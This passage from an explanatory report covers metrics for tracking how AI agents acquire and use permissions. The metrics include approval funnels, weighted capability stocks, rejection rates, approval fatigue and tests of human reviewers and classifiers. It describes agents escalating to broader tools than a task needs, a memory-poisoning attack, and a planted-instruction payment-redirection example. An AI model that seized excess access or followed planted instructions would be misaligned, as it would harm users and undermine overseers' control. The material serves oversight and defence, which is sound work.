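### What a change at each stage can mean

An increase in proposals often reflects new work. If the company starts sending refund tickets to the operations agent, the agent will need access to the payment system. An increase can also mean that the agent lacks access it regularly needs, for example if it requests the same temporary credential for every ticket because nobody has given it a standing one. Manipulated input can also cause an increase, when text in a ticket or document leads the agent to request access that the task doesn't require.

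Sorting proposals by task and capability helps separate these explanations. A rise in requests for the orders connector that matches a rise in order tickets is probably due to workload. Requests for permission to send external email while the agent is removing duplicate orders deserve a closer look. For learned skills, the manipulation can start long before a proposal appears. Chalef and colleagues cite the MINJA attack, in which someone who can only send queries to an agent gets it to write malicious records into its own memory. A service that drafts skills from such records could turn one planted instruction into a proposal weeks later.

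Approvals can increase because requests improve or because review becomes less strict. An agent that used to ask for the entire database and now asks for read access to one table should get more approvals. The approval rate would also rise if somebody relaxed the policy or if reviewers stopped reading carefully. To check for a policy change, the team can run a fixed sample of old requests through the current automatic checks and see whether any that used to fail now pass.

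Ten of June's 120 approvals had not led to activation by the end of the month, perhaps because the provider failed, somebody forgot to issue the credential or the delivered resource was broader than the reviewer had approved. The agent's existing capabilities can also block activation. For example, Zhu and Wang's design can enforce a rule that an agent may have the capability to read sensitive data or to publish externally, but not both at once. The second request would then fail at activation, even though it would have been acceptable alone. Under a rule like this, an agent's activation rate could fall as it accumulates capabilities, even if its requests don't change.

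At the end of June, the invented agent had 44 activated capabilities that it had not used. Unused capabilities may indicate that an agent requests more than it needs. A cautious agent, or one with a prompt that tells it to prepare thoroughly, might ask for five tools and use two. But a ticket can also close before the agent needs its new connector, and some capabilities are meant for rare emergencies.

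Frequent use of skills also need not mean that they help. Li reports this finding from one benchmark of changing skill libraries, and Chalef and colleagues' results include examples of it. On 625 enterprise tasks, agents opened at least one skill in 93% to 100% of runs. With skills, each agent configuration passed 73 to 94 tasks that it had failed without them, but failed 14 to 32 that it had passed. In some of those failures, the agent had read the skill written for that task.

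That 93% to 100% is the share of runs in which an agent opened a skill, whereas the last stage of the funnel is the share of capabilities that an agent used. The library for those tasks contained 275 skills, so if every run had opened only the same one, the first share would have been 100% and the second less than 1%.

### Cohorts and calendar months

June's funnel is a cohort count, which follows the 200 proposals made in June. A calendar count includes every event that happened during the month, whenever the proposal was made. Calendar counts are easier to produce and useful for planning reviewers' time, but their ratios are not true conversion rates. If a team approves 40 requests in a month and activates 50 capabilities, some of them approved in earlier months, the apparent conversion rate is 125%.

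Cohort counts have a different problem because recent items have had less time to progress. By the end of the month, the agent had had almost four weeks to use a capability activated on 3 June, but only a day or two to use one activated on 29 June. The 60% use rate doesn't adjust for this difference, so it will usually be lower than the eventual rate.

Suppose that 80 of the 110 invented activations took place by 20 June and that the agent used 56 of them, or 70%. The other 30 took place later, and the agent had used only ten of them by the end of the month. That makes 66 out of 110, the reported 60%. If the agent eventually used 70% of the later group as well, the final figure would be 77 out of 110, or 70%. A team that reran the query in August might think that the agent had become less wasteful, although the increase came only from the extra time.

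For routine reporting, the best remedy is a fixed follow-up period. The team could report the share of capabilities used within 14 days of activation, counting only those activated at least 14 days ago. The June figure would not be complete until mid-July, but it would be comparable with any other month's. The same remedy works for requests still pending when the month closes.

If the team can't wait, it can use the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when they have observed some patients for longer than others. For each day $t$ after activation, let $r_t$ be the number of capabilities that are still unused and under observation, and let $u_t$ be the number first used that day. The estimated share used within $d$ days is

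$$U(d) = 1 - \prod_{t=1}^{d}\left(1 - \frac{u_t}{r_t}\right).$$

Of ten hypothetical capabilities, the agent first uses four on day one. Data for three others stops after day one because the month ends, and the agent first uses one of the remaining three on day two. The raw share is 5/10, or 50%. The estimate is $1 - (6/10)(2/3)$, or 60%, because it doesn't count the three with only one day of data as failures. It assumes that they would have behaved like the others, which may be wrong if the work at the end of the month is unusual. Capabilities that an operator revokes before first use need a separate category, since waiting longer will not lead to their use.

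### Counts from an agent that edits itself

Published counts from real funnels are rare. The most relevant come from Ouroboros, an agent that can change its own tools, prompts and core code. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) reports on a deployment called Hope that ran for 161 days up to 6 August 2026. Users could suggest changes, but the agent decided which to pursue.

Each proposed edit first goes through fixed checks. The software takes a fingerprint of the edit, and a panel of language models reviews the edit. Before accepting it, the software checks the fingerprint again, so that the agent can't alter the code after the review. Depending on the owner's settings, another reviewer may examine how the edit affects the whole codebase. These settings affect how strict the review is, so the block rate may change because the owner changed them.

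Hope's record lists 1,522 reviewed attempts at self-editing, 1,085 self-modification commits (saved changes to its code) and a "recent" review block rate of 63.5%. These figures can't describe one funnel with a constant block rate. If reviewers had blocked 63.5% of all attempts, only about 556 would have passed, roughly half the number of commits. Dividing commits by attempts, which gives 71%, therefore isn't a reliable way to calculate the conversion rate. Razzhigaev and colleagues don't define "recent", and the reviewers may have become stricter over time. The commit count may also include changes that restored an earlier version, which the system exempts from review.

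Many of the commits probably weren't capability acquisitions. One of the two edits the paper describes in detail was a repair that stopped the agent from sending the same message twice. Building a capability funnel from this record would require identifying the edits that widened what the agent could do. The counts show that such an agent can produce a lot of data, at almost seven commits a day. But they come from a single deployment, and the reviewing models may share the agent's blind spots, so 63.5% is not a useful benchmark for other systems.

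### Growth outside the funnel

An agent can also gain capability without making a proposal. The hardest case to notice is a permitted call that returns more than anyone expected, such as a read-only computer that comes with an administrator credential. Unless the system checks what was delivered, the log would contain the same approved request and activation as an ordinary acquisition.

The log therefore needs the approved scope and the delivered scope as separate fields. Let $P$ be the set of actions that the reviewer approved and $D$ the set that the delivered credential makes possible. The excess is

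$$D \setminus P,$$

meaning everything in $D$ that is not in $P$. If the operations agent was approved to read and correct orders, and its credential also works for customers' payment details, the access to payment details is the excess. A team can count the share of activations with any excess. It should not treat unknown permissions as absent. Zhu and Wang's software assumes a safe upper limit for anything it can't determine, or leaves the resource in quarantine if no such limit exists.

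An agent can also gain capabilities through its memory. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) discusses robots that keep learning after deployment, and argues that months of good behavior can't prove that a robot's authority hasn't widened through a saved memory or a new skill. A saved note that a glass shelf bends and needs a lighter grip is harmless, but a saved general rule to override grip limits when uncertain changes what the robot will treat as allowed. The operations agent's note on cleaning up duplicate orders could become a standing instruction in the same way.

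Qin and colleagues propose that software should classify every action by its effect and require the operator's signature for anything that widens the agent's authority. They disclose that they built their example system and acknowledge that its protection depends on classifying effects correctly. A team without such a system can at least keep fingerprints of the agent's memory and instruction files, as Metere does for skills, and count the edits that have no matching approval. Most of these edits will be harmless notes, so the count shows how many changes there are to inspect and should stay separate from the funnel.

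Changing the model can also make an agent more capable. In Ouroboros, the agent could in principle switch to a different provider's model through an ordinary configuration change, and the new model might be more skilled or less likely to refuse. Razzhigaev and colleagues therefore treat the choice of model as a setting that needs auditing.

For tools, accounts and credentials, the team can compare what the agent holds with what came through the funnel. If $H_0$ is the set of capabilities held at the start of the month, $H_1$ the set held at the end and $A$ the set activated through the funnel in between, then

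$$X = H_1 \setminus (H_0 \cup A)$$

contains everything that arrived some other way and that the agent still has. The team should compare the actual items, because totals can match by coincidence when one unrecorded credential appears and another capability expires. A colleague may have added an item in $X$ by hand for a good reason, in which case the remedy is to record the approval. An empty $X$ does not rule out a broader scope on an existing credential or a new instruction in memory, so those need the separate checks on permissions and files.

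## How much capability the agent holds and uses

The acquisition funnel counts arrivals, but what an agent could do on a given day depends on its stock, meaning all the capabilities active at that moment. Capabilities leave the stock when an operator revokes them or when they expire. Over any period,

$$S_1 = S_0 + A - R - E,$$

where $S_0$ and $S_1$ are the numbers active at the start and end, $A$ is the number of activations, $R$ revocations and $E$ expiries. The invented operations agent started June with 300 active capabilities, so it ended the month with

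$$300 + 110 - 6 - 24 = 380.$$

Its net growth was 80/300, or 26.7%.

Slow removal can increase the stock as much as fast acquisition. In June the agent lost 30 capabilities, or 10% of its opening stock. If it gained 110 capabilities every month and lost 10% of what it held, its stock would grow to 1,100 and level off there, because monthly losses would also be 110. If it lost only 5% a month, the stock would level off at 2,200 with the same acquisition rate.

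If the company's credential systems list more active capabilities than this balance gives, the surplus may come from failed removals, capabilities that arrived outside the funnel, or both. Renewals need a consistent counting rule. Logging each renewal as an expiry followed by an activation gives the right number of active capabilities but inflates the counts of both additions and removals.

### What one permission can contain

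A plain count of capabilities can be misleading because it gives each one the same importance. For example, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can save rules that let it run certain shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) without asking. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had created such a rule by June 2026, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had a rule for an interpreter, such as one that allows any Python command.

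Anthropic considers the interpreter rules essentially equivalent to unrestricted access, because a Python program can delete files, send data over the network and start other programs. Each rule is one line in a settings file, but a user with one such line has given the agent far more access than a user with forty lines that each allow one specific test. If both percentages are shares of all active users, about 1.5% of users had only narrower shell rules.

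The settings file also doesn't show which rules are in force. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, and very broad rules stay in the file but have no effect until the user switches modes. 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, where the agent doesn't need a saved rule.

What the agent could reach is a better starting point than an inventory of its credentials. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines an agent's "blast radius" as the resources and effects that one mistake can reach before a new authorization decision is required. It also describes a database incident in which the agent's credential worked on both the primary data and the recovery data. An inventory would have listed one credential, even though it put both the original data and the backup at risk.

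What counts as one capability is partly a choice. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a team should limit access at several levels, including which tools an agent sees, which arguments it can pass to them and how much data it gets back. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, give a banking example. A user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and update the rent payment, but the notice contains planted instructions to redirect a different payment to an attacker. Both changes use the same tool with different arguments. A count of tools would be the same whether the agent could change only the rent or every scheduled payment.

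### Weighting by possible damage

One remedy is to weight each capability by the damage it could do. The framework for agentic AI from IMDA, a Singapore government body, lists the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions among the factors that determine risk. Data sensitivity matters too, because even an agent that only reads medical records can cause a leak that nobody can undo. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) scores data sensitivity from 0 for public data to 3 for restricted data such as health records and private keys.

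A team could score all three factors from 0 to 3. Let $r_i$ be the reach of capability $i$, $v_i$ its irreversibility and $d_i$ the sensitivity of its data. One possible weighted stock is

$$W = \sum_i 2^{\,r_i + v_i + d_i},$$

so each extra point doubles a capability's weight. The scores below are invented.

| Invented capability | Reach | Irreversibility | Data sensitivity | Weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
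| Read order statuses | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Correct and delete orders | 1 | 2 | 2 | 32 |
| Run any Python command | 3 | 3 | 3 | 512 |

If 109 of June's 110 activations had been permissions to read order statuses and the other had been the Python permission, the Python permission would have been less than 1% of the additions by count but 70% by weight.

The weights are judgements, and they can change which agent scores higher. Under this formula, an agent with only the Python permission scores 512, and an agent with 100 permissions to read order statuses scores 200. If each point multiplied the weight by 1.5 instead of 2, the first agent would score about 38 and the second 150. The formula also assumes that one point of reach matters as much as one point of data sensitivity, which a hospital or a warehouse might reasonably dispute.

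Published scales differ widely. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) gives permissions weights of 3, 2 or 1, so the most dangerous counts only three times as much as the least. *Recursive Governance* (2026) uses a ratio of 10, from 0.5 for reading internal data to 5 for irreversible actions such as wire transfers. Sharma and colleagues use 1, 3, 9 and 27 for calls that a task doesn't need. Independent experts agreed almost perfectly with the labels for required permissions in the dataset behind the 3/2/1 scale, but that doesn't establish that a top-tier permission is three times as bad as a bottom-tier one.

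Another problem with adding up weights is that a large number of harmless tools can dominate the total, as *Recursive Governance* points out. On its scale, 40 tools for reading internal data score 20, the same as four tools for irreversible transactions. The paper replaces the plain sum with a bounded formula that separates breadth of access from severity. A simpler safeguard is to report, next to the weighted total, how many capabilities have the highest scores.

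A sum can also miss dangerous combinations like the one that Zhu and Wang's activation rule prevents. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to both read confidential documents and send external email. In other cases, a sum counts the same capability twice. If the Python permission already lets the agent read order statuses, revoking 50 narrow permissions to read them would lower the total without reducing what the agent can do.

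Testing the controls directly avoids some of these problems. Sharma and colleagues take tasks with known solutions and present the software that controls an agent's calls with calls that the task doesn't need. Let $C^-$ be the set of those unnecessary calls and $w(c)$ the harm weight of call $c$. Their measure of excess privilege is

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\sum_{c \in C^-} w(c)\,\mathbf{1}[c \text{ is allowed}]}{\sum_{c \in C^-} w(c)},$$

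where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the software allows the call and 0 if it doesn't. They also report the share of necessary calls that get through, since software that refused everything would have no leakage.

Researchers tested five control systems on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a security benchmark for agents. Two systems had leakage scores within 0.009 of each other, but the slightly stricter one completed 37 percentage points more of the ordinary tasks. Tighter permissions therefore don't always make an agent less useful. The scores changed when the researchers used a different model to make the decisions or repeated the same questions, so a single test isn't enough. A company would also need its own set of tasks with known requirements, which an audit log doesn't provide.

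### Capabilities the agent never uses

The share of active capabilities that the agent has never used is a simple indicator of excess access. Sharma and colleagues note that researchers have long compared the rights granted to Android apps and cloud computing roles with the rights they use.

At the end of June, the operations agent had not used 44 of its 110 new capabilities. Suppose that all 44 are still active and that the agent has also never used 51 of its older ones. Then 95 of its 380 capabilities, or 25%, are unused. But the agent has had little time to use the new ones. If the month's 30 removals all came from the older group, the agent still holds 270 older capabilities, of which 51, or 19%, are unused. A month with many activations can therefore raise the overall unused share even if the agent is no more wasteful, unless the team applies a fixed follow-up period to this measure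 too.

When few tasks require a capability, the time since its last use is a weak test of whether the agent still needs it. In *The Agent Access Model*, published by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, Silverlock proposes reviewing a permission after it has gone unused across many successful runs. Under this proposal, the software recommends removal, but a person decides, because the permission may exist for a rare recovery procedure. An approved change applies only to later tasks. A log that separates reads from deletions could also show that an agent had used its orders connector hundreds of times but never to delete anything. The connector would count as used, but it would make sense to replace it with a read-only version.

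Using a permission doesn't prove that an agent needs it, either. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models and found that most of them sometimes chose a more powerful tool when a less powerful one was sufficient. The rate was below 10% for some models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. The rate rose substantially after tool failures, when many agents moved quickly to broader tools instead of trying other limited ones. If the operations agent used its Python permission whenever the orders connector timed out, a review of unused permissions would leave that permission in place.

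A team also should not try to make the agent's stock of capabilities as small as possible. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites an account of a year of internal deployments in which overly narrow permissions left agents working from incomplete information, while broad permissions let small mistakes have large consequences.

### Skills that have been shown to work

A team can also check whether the agent has shown that a learned skill works. The service that Chalef and colleagues describe gives each admitted skill one of three maturity tiers. A skill is provisional if it came from one successful task, corroborated if two or more separate tasks support it, and established once its trust value reaches a threshold that the company sets.

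A skill's trust value is the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate since admission. The interval is wider when there are fewer trials, so a short record lowers the trust value. The service counts a use as a trial only if strong evidence confirms that the task succeeded or failed, so abandoned tasks don't count. Three successes in three trials give a trust value of about 44%, ten in ten give about 72%, and 90 in 100 give about 83%.

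A second number, the search weight, affects how high a skill appears when the agent searches. If $n$ separate tasks supported the skill and it has had $s$ successes in $t$ trials, its search weight is

$$w = \frac{k\,\frac{n}{n+1} + s}{k + t},$$

where the constant $k$ sets how many trials the original evidence is worth. With $k = 4$, a new skill from a single task starts at 0.5. Four successful trials would raise it to 0.75, and four failures would lower it to 0.25.

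This ranking may also keep a good skill provisional after an early failure. An agent is less likely to choose a skill that appears low in its search results, so there may be little new evidence that the skill works. The service can retire provisional skills that agents don't use, which would lower the unused share even if the agent's choices didn't change.

A team could report how many of its active skills are in each tier. If provisional skills increase, the agent has more untested procedures. If established skills increase, more of its procedures have a record of success. Chalef and colleagues caution that trials don't show whether the skill caused the success, because the task might have been easy. A successful skill can also be unsafe. For example, a procedure for deleting duplicate orders could have an excellent record and still do serious damage if someone directed it at the wrong table.

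### How much latitude people give

The same 380 capabilities pose different risks depending on whether a person approves each call or the agent works alone for an hour. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how independently agents work, using millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the API that other companies use to build agents on Anthropic's models.

For Claude Code, the researchers measured each turn from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed around 45 seconds. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled or because people returned from holiday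 projects to more limited work tasks.

Turn length measures how people use an agent more than what it can do. A faster model can finish the same work in a shorter turn, and a user who attempts a larger project may produce a longer one. Turn length also rose smoothly across model releases, whereas Anthropic would have expected jumps if ability alone had caused the increase. Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Its internal data gives this some support. Between August and December, the success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Claude itself judged which tasks succeeded, and Anthropic's employees are not typical users.

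A smaller team would struggle to use the same percentile. If the operations agent's 4,000 June sessions averaged four turns each, only 16 turns would lie above the 99.9th percentile, and a few stalled database queries could move it. The 95th percentile would be more stable.

Experienced users also approved fewer actions individually. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 did so in over 40%. Part of the increase may come from users changing the default, which at the time required manual approval. The most active users may also have been more permissive from the start, so the figures don't show how much any one person's trust grew.

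Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. This doesn't necessarily mean that the agent behaved worse for them. Someone who reviews every action can refuse a bad one before it starts, while someone who approves actions automatically has to interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. A team that tracks interruptions should record the reason and the approval mode, because otherwise a change in how people supervise the agent could look like a change in its behavior.

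In *SWE-chat* (2026), an independent dataset of coding sessions with real users, users interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, and this rate changed little over time. They pushed back after about 46% of prompts, usually by correcting the agent once it had finished. Interruptions therefore capture only a small part of users' disagreement with an agent.

Agents given this much latitude can take many irreversible actions even if these are a small share of their calls. Anthropic used Claude to classify a sample of 998,481 tool calls by other companies' agents, and 0.8% were apparently irreversible. At that rate, an agent making 100,000 calls a month would take about 800 irreversible actions. Claude could not always tell real actions from simulated ones.

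Newer data measures an agent's latitude by how much work it does after each instruction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. The agent took about ten actions per prompt on average, with about five for novices and twelve for experts. Much of that gap seems to reflect differences in the work and the users. After adjustment for factors such as the type of task, its value and the model, each step up a five-level expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions, or about 41% more from novice to expert.

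On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans, unless the user had chosen another default. This change alone should raise the share of sessions without manual approval, so comparisons with later data need particular care. Logs need to record whether the user chose the mode or it was the default.

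## Rejection rates: what gates and reviewers turn down

How quickly an agent's stock of capabilities grows depends partly on how many of its requests the gates refuse. For a gate $g$, the rejection rate is the number of requests it refused, $R_g$, divided by the number it decided, $D_g$:

$$\rho_g = \frac{R_g}{D_g}.$$

Timeouts, technical faults and pending requests stay out of $D_g$, because the gate hasn't decided them.

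In the invented June data, automatic checks refused 50 of the operations agent's 200 proposals, or 25%. The other 150 went to human reviewers, who refused 30, or 20%. Between them, the gates refused 80 of 200 proposals, or 40%. Adding 25% and 20% would give 45%, which is wrong because the reviewers saw only the proposals that had passed the checks. The rates combine as

$$1 - (1 - 0.25)(1 - 0.20) = 0.40.$$

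A team should also split each gate's rate by reason. Suppose the reviewers refused 18 proposals because they were broader than the task needed, nine because the purpose was unclear and three because company policy forbade the access. These are 12%, 6% and 2% of the 150 decisions. If refusals for unclear purpose rose to 14% in July while the total stayed at 20%, the agent had probably started explaining its requests badly, and a team that tracked only the total would miss the change.

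### Resubmissions

The agent also resubmitted refused proposals 60 times in June, and the gates refused them each time. Counting submissions instead of proposals gives 140 refusals out of 260, or 53.8%.

The four percentages measure different things. The 25% shows how much the automatic checks filter out, and the 20% shows how often people refuse what reaches them. The 40% is the share of proposed capabilities that the agent didn't get, so it is the best of the four for comparing what the agent tries to acquire with what the company will allow. The 53.8% is the share of submissions that were refused. It is useful for planning the gates' workload, but it depends heavily on how often the agent resubmits. If the agent had resubmitted 300 times instead of 60, the figure would have been 76%, even with the same 200 proposals and the same judgements about them.

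The success rate of resubmissions is also worth reporting. In June it was zero. If 15 proposals had succeeded on a second try, the initial rejection rate would still have been 40%, but the final rate would have been 32.5%. A resubmission may succeed because the agent narrowed its request as the reviewer wanted, or because it found a wording or a reviewer that let the same access through. Comparing the scope of the two versions usually shows which happened.

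Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about agents' permission requests and then surveyed 115. They recommend that permission systems distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. Suppose a reviewer refuses the operations agent write access to every table in the orders database. If she objected to the number of tables, a new request for one table resolves her objection. If she objected to fixing duplicates by deleting records, the same request is an attempt to get round her decision. The log needs a field that records which of these she rejected, because the refusal otherwise looks identical in both cases.

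### Explanations for a low or high rate

A low rejection rate can come from good requests, lax rules or inattentive reviewers, and a high one can come from an agent that overreaches, a rule that is too strict or instructions that don't make clear what to ask for. Reason codes, decision times, second reviews and planted requests help to distinguish these causes. Planted requests are bad requests that the team submits on purpose to see whether reviewers refuse them.

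| Rate | Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Good requests | Second reviewers uphold the approvals, and reviewers refuse planted requests |
| Low | Lax rules | Reviewers apply the policy correctly, but harmful planted requests break no rule |
| Low | Inattentive reviewers | Decisions take a second or two, and reviewers approve planted requests that the policy forbids |
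| High | Overreach | Most reason codes cite excessive scope, and second reviewers uphold the refusals |
| High | A strict rule | One rule accounts for most refusals, and second reviewers reverse many of them |
| High | Unclear instructions | Reason codes cite a missing purpose, and better-explained resubmissions succeed |

A second review works best if the second person can't see the first decision. Agreement between the two can still mislead when reviewers approve nearly everything. Two people who each approve 97% of requests at random will agree $0.97^2 + 0.03^2$, or 94.2%, of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

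$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

which is 0 for the two random reviewers and 1 for perfect agreement. The sample should contain plenty of refusals, since a random sample from a gate with a 3% rejection rate would hold very few.

Decision time is weaker evidence, because it depends on what the prompt shows. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each about an agent's proposed actions, half of them malicious. Some actions were harmful only because of earlier steps, such as sending an auditor a file the agent had built from data the user wanted kept private. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

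| What the prompt showed | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | All requests refused | Median time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 26.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 33.3% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 40.0% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 45.0% | 33.2 s |

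The overall rejection rate rose from 27% to 45% although every group saw the same mix of requests. A company that redesigned its prompts could see a similar rise and wrongly conclude that its agent had become worse. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two groups had the same facts, and with only 20 people per group, the difference in how often they approved malicious requests could be due to chance. The study was exploratory and had no preregistered analysis.

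### Approval fatigue

People who face many prompts may start approving them without reading, a habit known as approval fatigue. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. The company takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

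A 97% approval rate could come from careful users of a well-behaved agent or from users who never read the prompts, and the rate alone can't show which. Users are willing to refuse Claude some things, since they reject 39% of plans. But people reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design, so 39% isn't a benchmark for how often they should refuse commands.

The 97% also leaves out every command that ran without a prompt. Sixty-two percent of users had used the mode that bypasses permission prompts or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. Removing harmless prompts raises the refusal rate for those that remain, just as a guard's block rate rises when harmless calls stop going through it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic found automatic approval inside a sandbox cut prompts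 by 84%. If all the removed prompts were harmless, a refusal rate of 3% would become 19%.

Uninformative prompts, as well as fatigue, can lead to bad approvals. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. One of its examples is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports that the paper examined. In 80 of those, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Even a careful reviewer may approve an uninformative prompt, so more careful review wouldn't solve this problem.

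Reducing the number of prompts doesn't necessarily make people stricter either. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions. Another group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw fewer prompts, 10.9 on average, but also blocked less of the overreach, about 40%. Most of their rules were set to "ask", and they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

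Eighteen actions may be too few to tire anyone. The assignment also wasn't fully random, because late recruits all joined the group with rules. The people who decided on every action spent about eight seconds on each decision, half the median time for the simplest prompts in Hossain and colleagues' study, yet they stopped a larger share of the unwanted actions. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but spending eight seconds on a decision doesn't prove carelessness.

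### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic also tested directly whether people notice a dangerous request. Through a research vendor, it paid 1,053 testers to work in a coding environment set up for the study. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but nobody told them which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the prompt didn't run the dangerous command.

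The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved and allowed six that they refused. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and both missed 110, or about 10% of the total.

Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so a person checking the classifier's decisions would have added very little. Together, the testers and the classifier stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. If the two had missed commands independently, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. The commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to catch as well.

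Testers refused about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one such command, so the figures compare different people. People who approve without reading get through prompts faster, so the testers who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor placed the commands at random points. A study with several planted commands per person could show whether individuals become less attentive.

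The 13.6% figure may also not apply to ordinary work. With 1,053 testers, the sampling error is only about two percentage points either way, but the test setting may have affected how careful people were. The testers weren't working in their own code and had nothing of their own to lose, and some may have assumed, correctly, that the test environment was safe. However, people who know they are being evaluated might take more care than usual. Anthropic's text calls the participants professional testers, while its chart caption calls them developers. The difference matters because spotting a dangerous shell command takes some expertise.

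Anthropic evaluated its own product and published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default. Its article doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't check whether they were the kinds the classifier catches best. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. These gaps affect the 89% more than the 13.6%, because the testers' answers don't depend on how the classifier works.

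Anthropic's data from real use show a difference in the same direction. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users were doing their own work, but they had chosen their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the sample included only flagged sessions from users who had agreed to share data.

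The software developer Simon Willison responded on his blog the day after the announcement. He accepted that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in files and web pages. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

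### Planting requests at a team's own gate

The rate at which people refused a bad request varied widely between studies: 13.6% in Anthropic's, 45% in Hossain and colleagues' with the simplest prompt, and 59.6% in Yan's when participants decided on every action. One likely reason is that bad requests were more common in some studies than in others. They made up half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study and seven of 18 in Yan's, but Anthropic's testers saw just one planted command per session. People who see a bad request every few minutes have more reason to keep looking for them. A team that wants to know how its reviewers perform in normal work should therefore plant bad requests rarely and at random times.

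The planted requests must also be clearly wrong. In Yan's study, 30 of the 34 people who decided on every action let the agent make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only seven let it post publicly that the user was traveling. The people who approved the call may just have been glad of the help, so counting their approvals as errors would make reviewers look worse than they are.

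Planted requests, like the guard's test calls, need a label in the log, and approving one should have no effect. Suppose the operations team planted ten requests in June and its reviewers refused eight. That would be encouraging, but the 95% Wilson interval for the refusal rate would run from 49% to 94%, so the team would need several months of tests to detect a moderate decline.

The team should report these results next to the share of harmless requests that reviewers approve, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every planted request. A target for the rejection rate would be useless, since reviewers could meet it by refusing requests at random.

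### Rare threats and false alarms

When bad requests are rare, even an accurate gate can be wrong most of the time it refuses something. Let $\pi$ be the share of requests that are bad, $s$ the share of bad requests that the gate refuses and $f$ the share of good requests that it refuses by mistake. The share of its rejections that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}.$$

For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 agent skills from two community registries in January 2026. They searched the files for suspicious patterns and found 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated environment with fake passwords, and 762 showed at least one warning sign, such as contacting an undocumented website. Two researchers examined those 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection.

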